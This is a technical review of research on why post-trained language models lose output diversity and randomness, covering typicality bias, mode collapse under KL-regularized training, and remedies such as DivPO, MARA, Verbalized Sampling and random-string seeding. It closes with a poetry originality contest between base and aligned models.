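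Slocum and colleagues suggest that the same process would make a model use one of two synonyms nearly all the time. Raters must prefer one at least slightly for this to happen, because an exact tie leaves the proportions unchanged. They also explain why some amplification may be useful. Raters disagreed on 37% of the pairs in one widely used dataset, and much of that disagreement was probably random error. If 60% of raters choose the correct answer and the rest make a mistake, a model should give the correct answer more than 60% of the time. But the training objective treats that case the same way as a disagreement over two equally good poems.

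### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a systematic reason why raters would favour some good answers over others. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias. They measure familiarity by the probability that a base model gives the text, and write the reward as

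$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (Their formula also has a noise term, which doesn't affect the result.) Putting this reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The last factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so training raises their reference probabilities to a power greater than 1, which is like sampling at a temperature below 1. The results for the model that gives 7 a probability of 0.12 are as follows.

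| Power | Probability of 7 | Probability of each other number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 0.12 | 0.088 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.002 |

At the start, 7 is only about a third more likely than any other number. Raising the probabilities to the power of 10 turns that lead into a large majority. This resembles what West and Potts found when they compared base and aligned models.

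To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with the largest Llama 3.1 base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the base model of GLM 4.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

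This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but part of that preference may be sound judgement. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable under a base model.

The estimate also gives little information about how strong the narrowing should be. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power would be 6.7, and the model in the example would answer 7 in 44% of cases. But the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while the researchers measured the average per token. For an answer of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total, which reduces the power to 1.03. A number is only a token or two long, so the higher power might apply to it, but this would extrapolate from ratings of ordinary answers to a task the raters never saw.

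Ansari's results suggest that typicality bias can't fully explain how models choose random numbers. Sharpening raises probabilities to a power, which never changes their order, so a base model's favourite number should remain the favourite. But it changed in seven of the eight pairs listed in the last section. Some of those base models only slightly favoured one number, and they received a different prompt, but the favourite changed even for Qwen3-1.7B, where it had been clear. Something other than sharpening must have caused the change, such as the SFT data or a reward that favoured particular numbers.

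*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that such biases, where they exist, persist as preference datasets grow, unlike random errors, which average out.

### The claim that the objective is designed to collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from the same formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. By "mode collapse" they mean that a model gives high probability to only some of the good answers. They argue that in common settings the optimum itself is collapsed, so better data, more computing power and perfect training would not help. The argument depends on the rewards, the reference probabilities and β.

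If two answers are equally likely in the reference model but their rewards differ, the higher-scoring answer becomes exp(Δ*r*/β) times as likely as the other. For a reward difference of 0.1, this factor is more than 10<sup>43</sup> when β is 0.001, a value the researchers describe as common, but only 2.7 when β is 0.1. A weak penalty (small β) therefore concentrates the model's outputs on the highest-scoring answers, even when they score only slightly higher, while a strong penalty keeps more variety but also more low-scoring answers.

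When answers earn equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference model, so an answer that was rare stays rare relative to the common ones. This is the usual situation in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer earns 1. GX-Chen and colleagues count the result as collapse if the reference model strongly favoured one correct answer. But the optimal policy is no more lopsided among correct answers than the reference model was, so equal rewards explain why training fails to add variety, but not why variety disappears.

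Where both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β decides which answer wins. The two end up equally likely when

$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2) - r(y_1)}{\log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)\big)}$$

In a small simulation, one good answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and another had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. By the formula, the model should switch from the first answer to the second when β falls below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained model did switch when the researchers lowered β from 0.15 to 0.10.

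The title *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore claims more than the mathematics supports. The abstract is more careful, both in the 2025 version and in the one presented at the ICLR conference. In both, common settings such as a weak penalty and equal verifiable rewards only "tend to" produce a concentrated optimum. If a model's outputs start out varied and equally good answers receive equal rewards, the same formula predicts no narrowing.

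### Random choice between 1 and 2

GX-Chen and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-3B to generate either 1 or 2 with equal probability, and trained it with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with many penalty weights and random starting points. In all but one of the runs that learned the task, the model ended up giving only a single number, usually 1, which it had already favoured before training.

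Equal rewards should have preserved the starting proportions, so the formula alone does not explain this result. A strong initial preference for 1 could explain some of the runs, but not those that ended on 2, because the optimum never reverses which of two equally rewarded answers is more likely. Training must have moved those models away from the optimum, possibly because the model learns from its own answers. If 1 happens to come up more often in a batch, training reinforces it more often, and the next batch contains even more of it.

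The researchers' remedy, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds a bonus to good answers that are rare in the reference model. In each batch, it takes the most probable good answer, *z*, as an anchor and gives every other good answer the anchor's reward plus a bonus of

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The bonus exactly offsets the difference in reference probability, so the new optimum gives all good answers the same probability. In the example with eleven numbers, 7 would be the anchor. At β = 0.1, the bonus for each other number would be only 0.1 × log(0.12/0.088), or 0.03, on top of a reward of 1. In many of the MARA runs on the 1-or-2 task, the model learned to give the two numbers about equally often, and it learned the format just as well as in the ordinary runs.

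This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning need not destroy a model's ability to choose randomly. But the evidence is narrow, because the model was trained and tested on a single request with two possible answers. The researchers did not check whether it improved at other random choices or kept its scores on standard benchmarks.

MARA brought smaller gains on ordinary chat. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 10,000 user prompts with a reward model, then collected ten answers to each prompt in a separate test set. GRPO and RLOO in the table are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The reversed penalty measures the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one.

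| Model | Reward on test set | Distinct answers out of ten | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

A reward model not used in training gave MARA's test answers the highest scores. The version with the reversed penalty also gave more distinct answers than the starting model, though each figure has a standard error of about 0.25. Neither version restored semantic diversity.

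*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a related change, dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it. A common answer then receives less reward each time than an equally good rare one, and the model's probabilities become proportional to the original rewards. Eleven equally good numbers would end up equally likely, without any penalty to prevent collapse.

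### Narrow training data without any reward

SFT can produce the same narrowing without raters or rewards. It minimises the average of −log π(*y*) over the training answers, which is lowest when π matches the distribution of those answers. So if 70% of the training answers to "pick a random number" were 7, a model that fitted the data perfectly would answer 7 in 70% of cases. Preference optimisation would then take this model as its reference, and even equal rewards for all answers would leave the figure at 70%.

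Springer and colleagues tested this directly with a collection of short stories labelled by topic and persona. They built training sets of about 200,000 stories each, one covering five topics in equal numbers, another 14 and another 48. Models trained on more topics wrote stories with a greater variety of topics. The same happened with personas when the sets contained eight, 12 or 23 of them.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's outputs more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models start out more varied than the data they should match, and that SFT can bring a model closer to that data whether its outputs are too varied or too uniform. The paper concludes that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. DPO does not always reduce diversity either. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 Think line became slightly more diverse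 during DPO on three mathematics and programming tasks.

### Preferring rare answers

If the data determine what a model learns to favour, a developer can choose preference pairs that favour variety. Lanchantin and colleagues do this with Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO). The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO would then pair the best answer with the worst. DivPO instead pairs the most unusual of the high-scoring answers, as preferred, with the most typical of the low-scoring ones, as rejected. A threshold sets how far below the best score an answer may fall and still count as high-scoring. Training then proceeds as in ordinary DPO.

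In their test closest to random choice, they asked for a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. They measured diversity as the number of different names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid answers, over 10,000 attempts. DivPO raised diversity by up to 30% compared with the starting model and up to 46% compared with DPO, without lowering the quality score. It also spread answers more evenly among the most common names, cities and occupations, which a count of different values would not measure.

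Every valid answer in this task counted as equally good, so DPO's optimum would again have kept the starting proportions. But DPO reduced diversity, and the drop was larger when the model generated new training answers during training. That fits the explanation that a model trained on its own output reinforces the answers it already produces most often. As with the choice between 1 and 2, the researchers trained and tested on the same single prompt, so the result doesn't show that DivPO teaches a general ability to choose at random.

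A broader experiment trained the same Llama model on 10,000 real user prompts and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the reference model. The percentages in the table are values of DivPO's threshold, and the win rate is adjusted for length.

| Training | Different words in 32 answers | Entropy | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,393 | 316 | 23.6% | 2,643 |
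| DPO | 995 | 127 | 41.3% | 1,915 |
| DivPO, 20% | 1,178 | 189 | 44.1% | 1,835 |
| DivPO, 40% | 1,455 | 284 | 42.3% | 2,138 |
| DivPO, 50% | 1,910 | 506 | 31.3% | 3,878 |

DPO's answers were 28% shorter than the starting model's, which explains part of the drop in the number of different words. But entropy fell by 60%, far more than the shorter length would suggest. DivPO kept all of DPO's gain in quality and nearly all of the starting model's entropy when the threshold was 40%. At 50%, the win rate dropped by 11 points, so preserving variety reduced quality once the pool of preferred answers included mediocre ones.

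The drop in quality also depends on the task. When the researchers asked for five keywords for a story, DivPO with a 30% threshold produced 75% more diversity than DPO, with 6% lower quality. All these tests started with a model that had already been through post-training. DivPO prevented a further loss of diversity, but the experiments can't show whether it would recover the diversity Llama lost between the base model and Meta's aligned version.

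### Weighting variety separately

Slocum and colleagues change the penalty instead of the pairs. The KL divergence combines two quantities. One is the entropy of the trained model, *H*(π), which is high when its answers are varied. The other is the cross-entropy, *H*(π, π<sub>ref</sub>), which is high when it gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely. Ordinary training gives both the same weight, β, so a developer who wants more variety has to keep the model closer to the reference as well. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight, η:

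$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) + \eta\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The optimum is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\eta} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\eta}\right)$$

The raters' odds are now raised to the power 1/η. With β at 0.1 and η at 0.2, a response that 55% of raters prefer gets a probability of 73% instead of 88%, though one that 80% prefer still gets 99.9%. At η = 1 the model would reproduce the raters' split, apart from the influence of the reference model, but the researchers got better results from intermediate values because quality fell at high ones.

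In theory, the method is equivalent to sampling from the DPO model with a temperature of η/β applied to whole answers, instead of to each token as in ordinary sampling. The difference matters in long text. Asked twice for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, a DPO model wrote about a Dr. Amelia and her elderly father both times. At a per-token temperature of 1.4, one of its stories broke down into fragments of computer code. A model trained with η set to twice β wrote two readable stories about different doctors, one whose mother had cancer and one whose sister was unconscious.

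The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons released by Bai and colleagues. They plotted each of three measures of diversity against each of three measures of quality. In all nine plots, Soft Preference Learning gave a better balance of diversity and quality than raising the temperature of the DPO model, and in six it beat every other sampling method they tried. Increasing diversity still eventually lowered quality.

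In a separate set of models tested on mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and more varied models did worse when they had only one attempt. On the hardest GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% over 128 attempts, and matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84. On the multiple-choice tests MMLU and TruthfulQA, setting η slightly above β improved both accuracy and calibration compared with DPO, so the method kept the benchmark gains at least at that mild setting.

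None of these tasks calls for a random choice, and the theory gives little reason to expect that applying a temperature to whole answers would have a special benefit in tasks that do. When an answer is a single token, such as 7 or 2, this method changes the odds between answers exactly as an ordinary temperature does. West and Potts had already tried ordinary temperatures of up to 3, and their aligned models still chose numbers less evenly than the base model.

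### Changing what supervised training teaches

Other methods act during SFT, before there is any reward. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Spectrum Tuning, which Sorensen and colleagues introduced in 2025, as training on diverse valid outputs. If the training answers to a request are spread over many good possibilities, the model that fits them best will spread its answers in the same way. For random numbers, this would mean training on answers in which every number appears equally often. But a developer needs varied answers for every kind of request, including requests nobody thought to collect.

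Springer and colleagues get around that difficulty by adding labels during pretraining, so that the variety comes from the pretraining text. In the controlled experiment with short stories, models trained this way depended much less on the variety of the SFT data. The range of personas they produced hardly changed, even when the training set contained very few.

Their largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, closed most of the gap in story diversity between ordinary SFT and an ordinary base model. Its own base model, which was also trained on labels, scored 8.27 for diversity, and SFT left that almost unchanged at 8.30. The two smaller models each lost about 0.6. On GSM8K, the models scored at most half a percentage point below their ordinary counterparts, and the largest scored higher, at 36.4% against 35.4%.

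Most of the benefit disappears if a developer skips part of the procedure. With labels only during SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06 for story diversity, compared with 6.64 for ordinary SFT and 7.67 for the full method. When the largest model answered without first writing labels, its score fell from 8.30 to 7.01. Writing the labels also makes each output slightly longer.

The researchers tested the method on stories and chat prompts, not on random numbers or games. Their labels record details such as topics, places and characters, which vary between stories but don't distinguish one number from another. A model that varies its topics could still answer 7 every time it is asked for a random number, unless the labels also recorded the choice that needs to be random.

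## Whether the ability is lost or only unused

The methods in the last section change how a model is trained, but most users can only change the prompt. If an aligned model can still produce random or varied output when the request is worded differently, post-training has changed what it usually does more than what it can do. Jang and colleagues, who compared base and aligned models on random draws, also tested this by giving GPT-4o the same task worded ten ways.

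### Ten ways of asking

The prompts stated the same five distributions as in that comparison, including the 70/30 choice. Eight requests were for one draw per call, repeated 200 times. The other two were for a description of the whole distribution in one answer. The table shows the average total variation distance from the stated distributions.

| Request | Distance |
|---|---|
| One draw, with no further help | 0.52 |
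| One draw, after a report of the model's past errors | 0.47 |
| One draw, after an apology for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| One draw, with the errors described in the third person | 0.50 |
| One draw, with a warning about repeating one answer | 0.52 |
| One draw, after 20 example draws | 0.50 |
| One draw, after silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| One draw, using a written sampling procedure | 0.48 |
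| A list of 20 draws | 0.03 |
| A list of probabilities | 0.03 |

The failure is clearest in the sampling procedure, where the model had to write down a random number between 0 and 1, then pick the option whose range contained it. For the 70/30 choice, any number up to 0.7 meant the first option. The model followed the rule correctly, but its numbers were not random enough. They all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it picked the first option all 200 times.

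The two successful requests are weaker evidence than their scores suggest. The prompt had already stated the distribution, so the model had to do little more than copy the probabilities. Ordinary software then drew the 200 samples, and even a perfect random number generator would miss these targets by about 0.04 on average after that many draws.

GPT-4o arranged the items in its lists in the right proportions rather than drawing them at random. It wrote nearly the same list in the same order each time, and for a fair coin it mostly alternated heads and tails. When Jang and colleagues asked for a one-item list, the distance went back up to between 0.30 and 0.60.

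Post-training made single draws worse but did not weaken this ability to get the proportions right. On the same five distributions, lists written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model had an average distance of 0.08, and lists written by its aligned version had an average distance of 0.06.

### Why temperature cannot close the gap

Whether a higher temperature can help depends on how far apart the model's scores for the options are. Researchers measure this gap, *g*, in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, and a gap of *g* makes one option *e*<sup>*g*</sup> times as likely as the other. Temperature divides the gap, so the setting needed to reach the right odds is

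$$e^{g/T} = \frac{p_A}{p_B} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{g}{\ln(p_A/p_B)}$$

For the 70/30 choice, GPT-4o's gap was more than 14 nats, which made the first option over a million times as likely as the second. A 70/30 split corresponds to a gap of 0.85 nats, so the temperature would have to be near 17 to produce it. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2, at which the second option would come up about once in 1,100 attempts.

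Stating the distribution widened the gap, which was 6.5 nats without the instruction. When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, the model switched to the other option and gave it every time. It seems to have treated "70% A, 30% B" as a hint that the right answer was A.

No single high temperature would suit every request, even if the interface allowed it. By the same formula, a choice between three options in Jang and colleagues' tests would need a temperature of about 7, and one between five options would need more than 50. Such temperatures would also make irrelevant tokens more likely, a problem West and Potts suspected at temperatures of up to 3. And if two options should be equally likely but the model gives one a higher probability, no finite temperature makes them equal.

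Temperature also never changes which option is most likely. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked a small aligned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 68%, and raising the temperature could bring that down towards 50% but no further. Even when they used the correct answers to choose the best temperature for each of 100 distributions, they removed only 19% of the error.

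In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature as high as 10. The draws still clearly failed statistical tests, and more answers were in the wrong format.

### Estimating a distribution the prompt does not state

Jang and colleagues' survey experiment is a better test of what a model knows, because the prompt did not contain the answer. They had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew Research Center survey questions in the role of 100 described people. The resulting distributions were on average 0.46 away from the real respondents' distributions. When they instead asked the model to estimate the whole population's answers in one call, the distance fell to 0.22.

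The model was very consistent when answering as a described person. The researchers repeated 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each, and in 57 of them the model's answer never varied. This is not an error in itself, since a real person would also mostly stick to one opinion. But each description gave only six traits, such as age, income and party, and real people who share all six still disagree. Drawing the descriptions from the people who had answered each question did not help, and the distance was 0.48.

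Changing the prompt recovered some of the missing variety. When the researchers varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the description between calls, the distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. This is useful for simulations that need a separate answer from each person, which a population-level estimate cannot supply.

A distance of 0.22 is still large, because more than a fifth of the probability is in the wrong place. But asking the model for an estimate worked better than simulating people even on the 25 questions it estimated worst, where the distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the simulated people.

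### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized Sampling applies the same idea to open-ended writing. Zhang and colleagues, who had traced the loss of variety to raters' preference for typical text, proposed asking a model for, for example, five jokes with the probability of each. They argue that a model trained to give the most typical response will give a varied set when asked for a distribution, because a varied set is the typical response to that request.

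They tested Verbalized Sampling on poems with the larger Tulu models that West and Potts had used. The base model's semantic diversity was 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, diversity fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30%, about two thirds of the base model's level.

Some of this gain comes from asking for several poems at once, because the earlier poems are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them. A request for five poems without probabilities is therefore the fairer comparison. In the table, a judge model scores quality, and both measures run from 0 to 100.

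| Model | Diversity, one poem | Diversity, five | Diversity, five with probabilities | Quality, one poem | Quality, five | Quality, five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 15.2 | 68.6 | 65.6 | 63.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10.2 | 21.4 | 22.4 | 61.4 | 60.6 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 22.2 | 28.2 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 65.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13.2 | 26.8 | 26.0 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 77.0 |
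| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4 | 24.2 | 28.0 | 48.7 | 41.5 | 41.5 |

For Claude 4 Sonnet and o3, asking for five poems explains nearly all of the gain. Also asking for probabilities added more for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, though GPT-4.1's poems got worse. Human raters saw a similar pattern in jokes from another model. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of jokes 1.83 with ordinary prompts, 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as simply asking for all possible answers, or somewhat worse.

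When Zhang and colleagues asked for US states with an ordinary prompt, they kept getting the same few, such as California and Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet wrote down probabilities for the states, the averages over ten attempts closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. This is good evidence that knowledge from pretraining survives. It doesn't show that the model gives each state an equal chance, however, because web text mentions some states more often than others.

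Verbalized Sampling also depends on whether the model can write sensible probabilities. Qwen2.5-1.5B could usually name the distribution it was supposed to follow, but Arabi and colleagues found that the probabilities it wrote were as inaccurate as its draws. The method therefore removed only about an eighth of the model's error.

### A thousand numbers at once or one at a time

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested whether seeing earlier draws also helps models generate random numbers. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to sample from 15 distributions, from a 70/30 coin flip to complicated continuous curves. Each model produced 1,000 numbers in a single answer and another 1,000 in separate calls, without outside tools.

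A set of numbers passed if a statistical test found no clear difference from the target. A perfect sampler would fail about once in 100 tests. With 1,000 draws the test is quite strict, since a 70/30 coin fails if its share of heads is off by about 4 percentage points.

When the models wrote all the numbers in one answer, the best model passed on six of the 15 distributions and the median model on one. In separate calls, ten of the eleven models passed on none, and the other passed only on the 70/30 coin. On that coin, no model's share of heads was off by more than 16 percentage points in a single answer, but eight models were off by 27 to 32 points in separate calls, about what they would get by nearly always giving the more likely result.

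A model that can see its earlier numbers can correct an imbalance, but the correction leaves a pattern. Gu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all its previous draws before each new one. The digits came out fairly evenly, but the model tended to avoid those it had just used, much as aligned models avoided repeats in West and Potts's sequences. For the two models that Zhao and colleagues tested at different lengths, the numbers stopped improving and drifted further from the target beyond about 1,000 draws.

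The failure in separate calls affects ordinary work. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical quiz questions each, one per call, with the correct answer placed at random among A, B, C and D. GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8% of the questions and at D in 5.5%. None of the six came close to an even split. A teacher who noticed the problem could fix it by shuffling the options with a program.

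### Deriving a choice from a random string

A model can also make its own randomness indirectly. *String Seed of Thought* proposes prompting the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from that string. Suppose a model playing rock-paper-scissors writes "k7Qz". The standard numeric codes of these characters are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so if 0 means rock, 1 means paper and 2 means scissors, the model plays scissors.

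This works because small biases in the characters largely cancel out in the sum. If the number of options, *M*, is prime and the characters are independent, the distance of the final choice from an even split is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n} 2\,TV_i$$

where *TV<sub>i</sub>* is the distance of character *i*'s remainder from an even split. With three options and characters that are each 0.2 away from even, the limit is 0.28 for one character but less than 0.0001 for ten. A model's characters are not really independent, but the paper gives a similar proof for correlated ones using a different calculation.

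Some models' results were close to ideal. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence in thousandths, another measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. A software random number generator scored 1.9 on the coin and 13.7 on the nine options.

| Model | 30/70 coin, ordinary prompt | 30/70 coin, with string | Nine options, ordinary prompt | Nine options, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
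| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290 | 34.2 |
| o4-mini | 86.1 | 13.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 | 260.6 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |

The researchers also used the method in rock-paper-scissors, against ten strong programs that looked for patterns in past moves. With the string, the model's average score stayed near zero, the best a player can guarantee. The model did worse when the prompt only told it to choose randomly, and it lost consistently when it could choose freely. An aligned model can therefore play a mixed strategy well, at least with the right instructions. The method is less reliable for models below about 8 billion parameters, which may get the calculation wrong.

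The method works only if the model can reason before it answers, but reasoning alone is not enough. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini and Qwen3 models still drew unevenly when they reasoned first. Qwen3 did worse with reasoning turned off, answering 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100. Foster found the opposite for the newer Qwen3.8, whose errors roughly doubled when it reasoned. A likely explanation is that reasoning helps when the model uses it to carry out a random procedure and hurts when the model uses it to argue for one answer.

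It is simpler to give the model a tool that generates random numbers. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can turn a random number from outside into a draw from a simple distribution, so the models mainly lack a reliable source of randomness. Zhao and colleagues say the usual workaround is to ask a model to write and run code. In Foster's tests of models from late 2026, a random number generator also removed most of the error.

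### Training a model to make single draws

Prompts and tools leave the model's own probabilities as they were. Arabi and colleagues changed them by using reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5-1.5B for matching a stated distribution. The model makes 64 draws for the same prompt, and a draw that produces outcome *x* earns

$$2\,\big(q(x) - \hat{p}(x)\big)$$

where *q* is the target probability and *p̂* is the share of the other 63 draws with the same outcome. If a fair coin comes up heads 50 times out of 64, each head earns about −0.56 and each tail about +0.59. No answer is always the best one, so the model cannot score well by repeating itself.

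The table shows results on 100 distributions of kinds absent from the model's training. The error is the median total variation distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance.

| Model | Error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the stated probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward for matching the distribution | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

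The version trained with rewards made better draws and kept its benchmark scores, although the supervised version seemed to show a severe trade-off. This is evidence against a strict limit, but it comes from one small model that still had most of its original error on these unfamiliar distributions. The model did much better on distributions closer to its training. After training on opinion surveys and draws from an urn, its error on new examples fell by 80 to 92%, while its MMLU score fell by 2.1 points.

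A main training run took about one hour on a single graphics processor. This might suggest the ability was still there and easy to bring back, but the model could also have learned it from scratch. Arabi and colleagues did not test the base model, so their results don't show which happened.

### When a model has to be unpredictable by default

Post-training changes the probabilities from which the software draws, so the ability to make a good random draw directly is not just unused. The model retains knowledge of what the distribution should look like and, if it is capable enough, can follow a procedure that produces it. The practical loss is small for a user who knows to ask for a list, a string or a piece of code. The aligned model may even be more useful than its base model, which is worse at following such instructions and far from perfect at random draws.

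The remedies fail if nobody realises that a choice needs to be random, or if the model, like Foster's Gemma 4, rarely uses its tool. Telling a model to be random is not enough either. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per call. The prompt said that each server should have an equal chance of inspection, so that an attacker could not exploit the pattern. With an even split, an attacker would succeed 75% of the time whichever server they chose. But the models inspected some servers so rarely that an attacker who had studied the pattern would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

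The same weakness matters when many copies of a model must make the same choice without communicating. In Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered 7 in 97% of calls when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. If 1,000 copies picked one of ten numbered queues this way, about 970 would join the same one. Asking each copy to describe an even distribution would not help, since they would all give the same description and still have to pick a queue. Each copy would need its own random string or random number generator, or a central program would have to assign the queues.

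## Whether originality falls along with variety

A player in hide-and-seek has to vary its choices, but someone who asks for a poem may read only one. West and Potts argue that aligned models lose originality as well as randomness. To support the claim about originality, the evidence has to show that individual answers became less original. Similarity between a model's answers doesn't show this, because a model could write the same startling poem for everyone who asks, or a different cliché for each of them.

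Rarity is one way to put a number on originality. Suppose half of all people would compare time to a river, and the rest would divide evenly among 50 other images, with 1% choosing each. Let *q*(*y*) be the share of people who would give answer *y*, and *p*(*y*) the probability that a model gives it. The average rarity *R* of the model's answers and their variety *H*, both in bits, are

$$R = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 q(y), \qquad H = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

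| Model | Rarity | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each image as often as people do | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Always says "river" | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always gives the same uncommon image | 6.6 | 0 |

*R* can never be smaller than *H*, so a model with varied answers must give some unusual ones. A model that always gives the same answer may be very original or very unoriginal, depending on which answer it gives. Rarity isn't sufficient for originality, since gibberish is also rare. Rarity can also be temporary, because an unusual image becomes common if enough people publish it.

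### The poetry contest

The editors of *I Am Code*, a book of AI poetry, had said that newer and more aligned models wrote worse poems. West and Potts tested this in a small contest between three 70-billion-parameter models: the Llama 3.1 base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full. They left out the smaller models, which were much worse at writing poems of the right length.

Each model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, the researchers picked five poems per model at random, 15 in all. Crowd workers then read two poems at a time and chose the more original one. In separate tasks, so that one question would not influence another, workers chose the more pleasant poem or the one they preferred. The four topics and three questions made 12 contests of 60 comparisons each, 720 in total. The researchers ranked the poems in each contest using a variant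 of the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows how often each model wrote the top-ranked poem.

| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu-Full | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model's winning coffee poem begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine, / Dance through my receptors within". The coffee poem that won on pleasantness describes a rich aroma, the dawn and a soothing friend. Overall, the base model's poems had the worst median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15, although one of them came first. West and Potts take this to mean that people disagreed a lot about the base model's poems.

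The rank correlation between preference and pleasantness averaged 0.34 over the four topics, while that between preference and originality averaged −0.08. Even if two rankings were unrelated, their average correlation over four contests of 15 poems would typically be about 0.13 away from zero. So the first correlation is probably real, but the second is consistent with no relationship. The crowd workers seem to have ignored originality rather than punished it. Training a model on preferences like these would reward pleasant poems and give original ones no particular advantage.

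### How much four winning poems can show

If each model had the same chance of writing the most original poem, the base model would win all four contests about once in 81 attempts. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but four contests are a small sample. Each ranking is also rough, because each poem was in only about eight comparisons per question.

Judging each model by the best of its five poems favours a model whose poems vary more in originality. Suppose two models' poems are equally original on average, but one model's poems are spread twice as widely around that average. The best of five is typically about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the more variable model's best poem will usually beat the other's. West and Potts chose this design deliberately because people judge poets by their best work. But the base model could have won just because its poems varied more, even if its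 typical poem was no more original.

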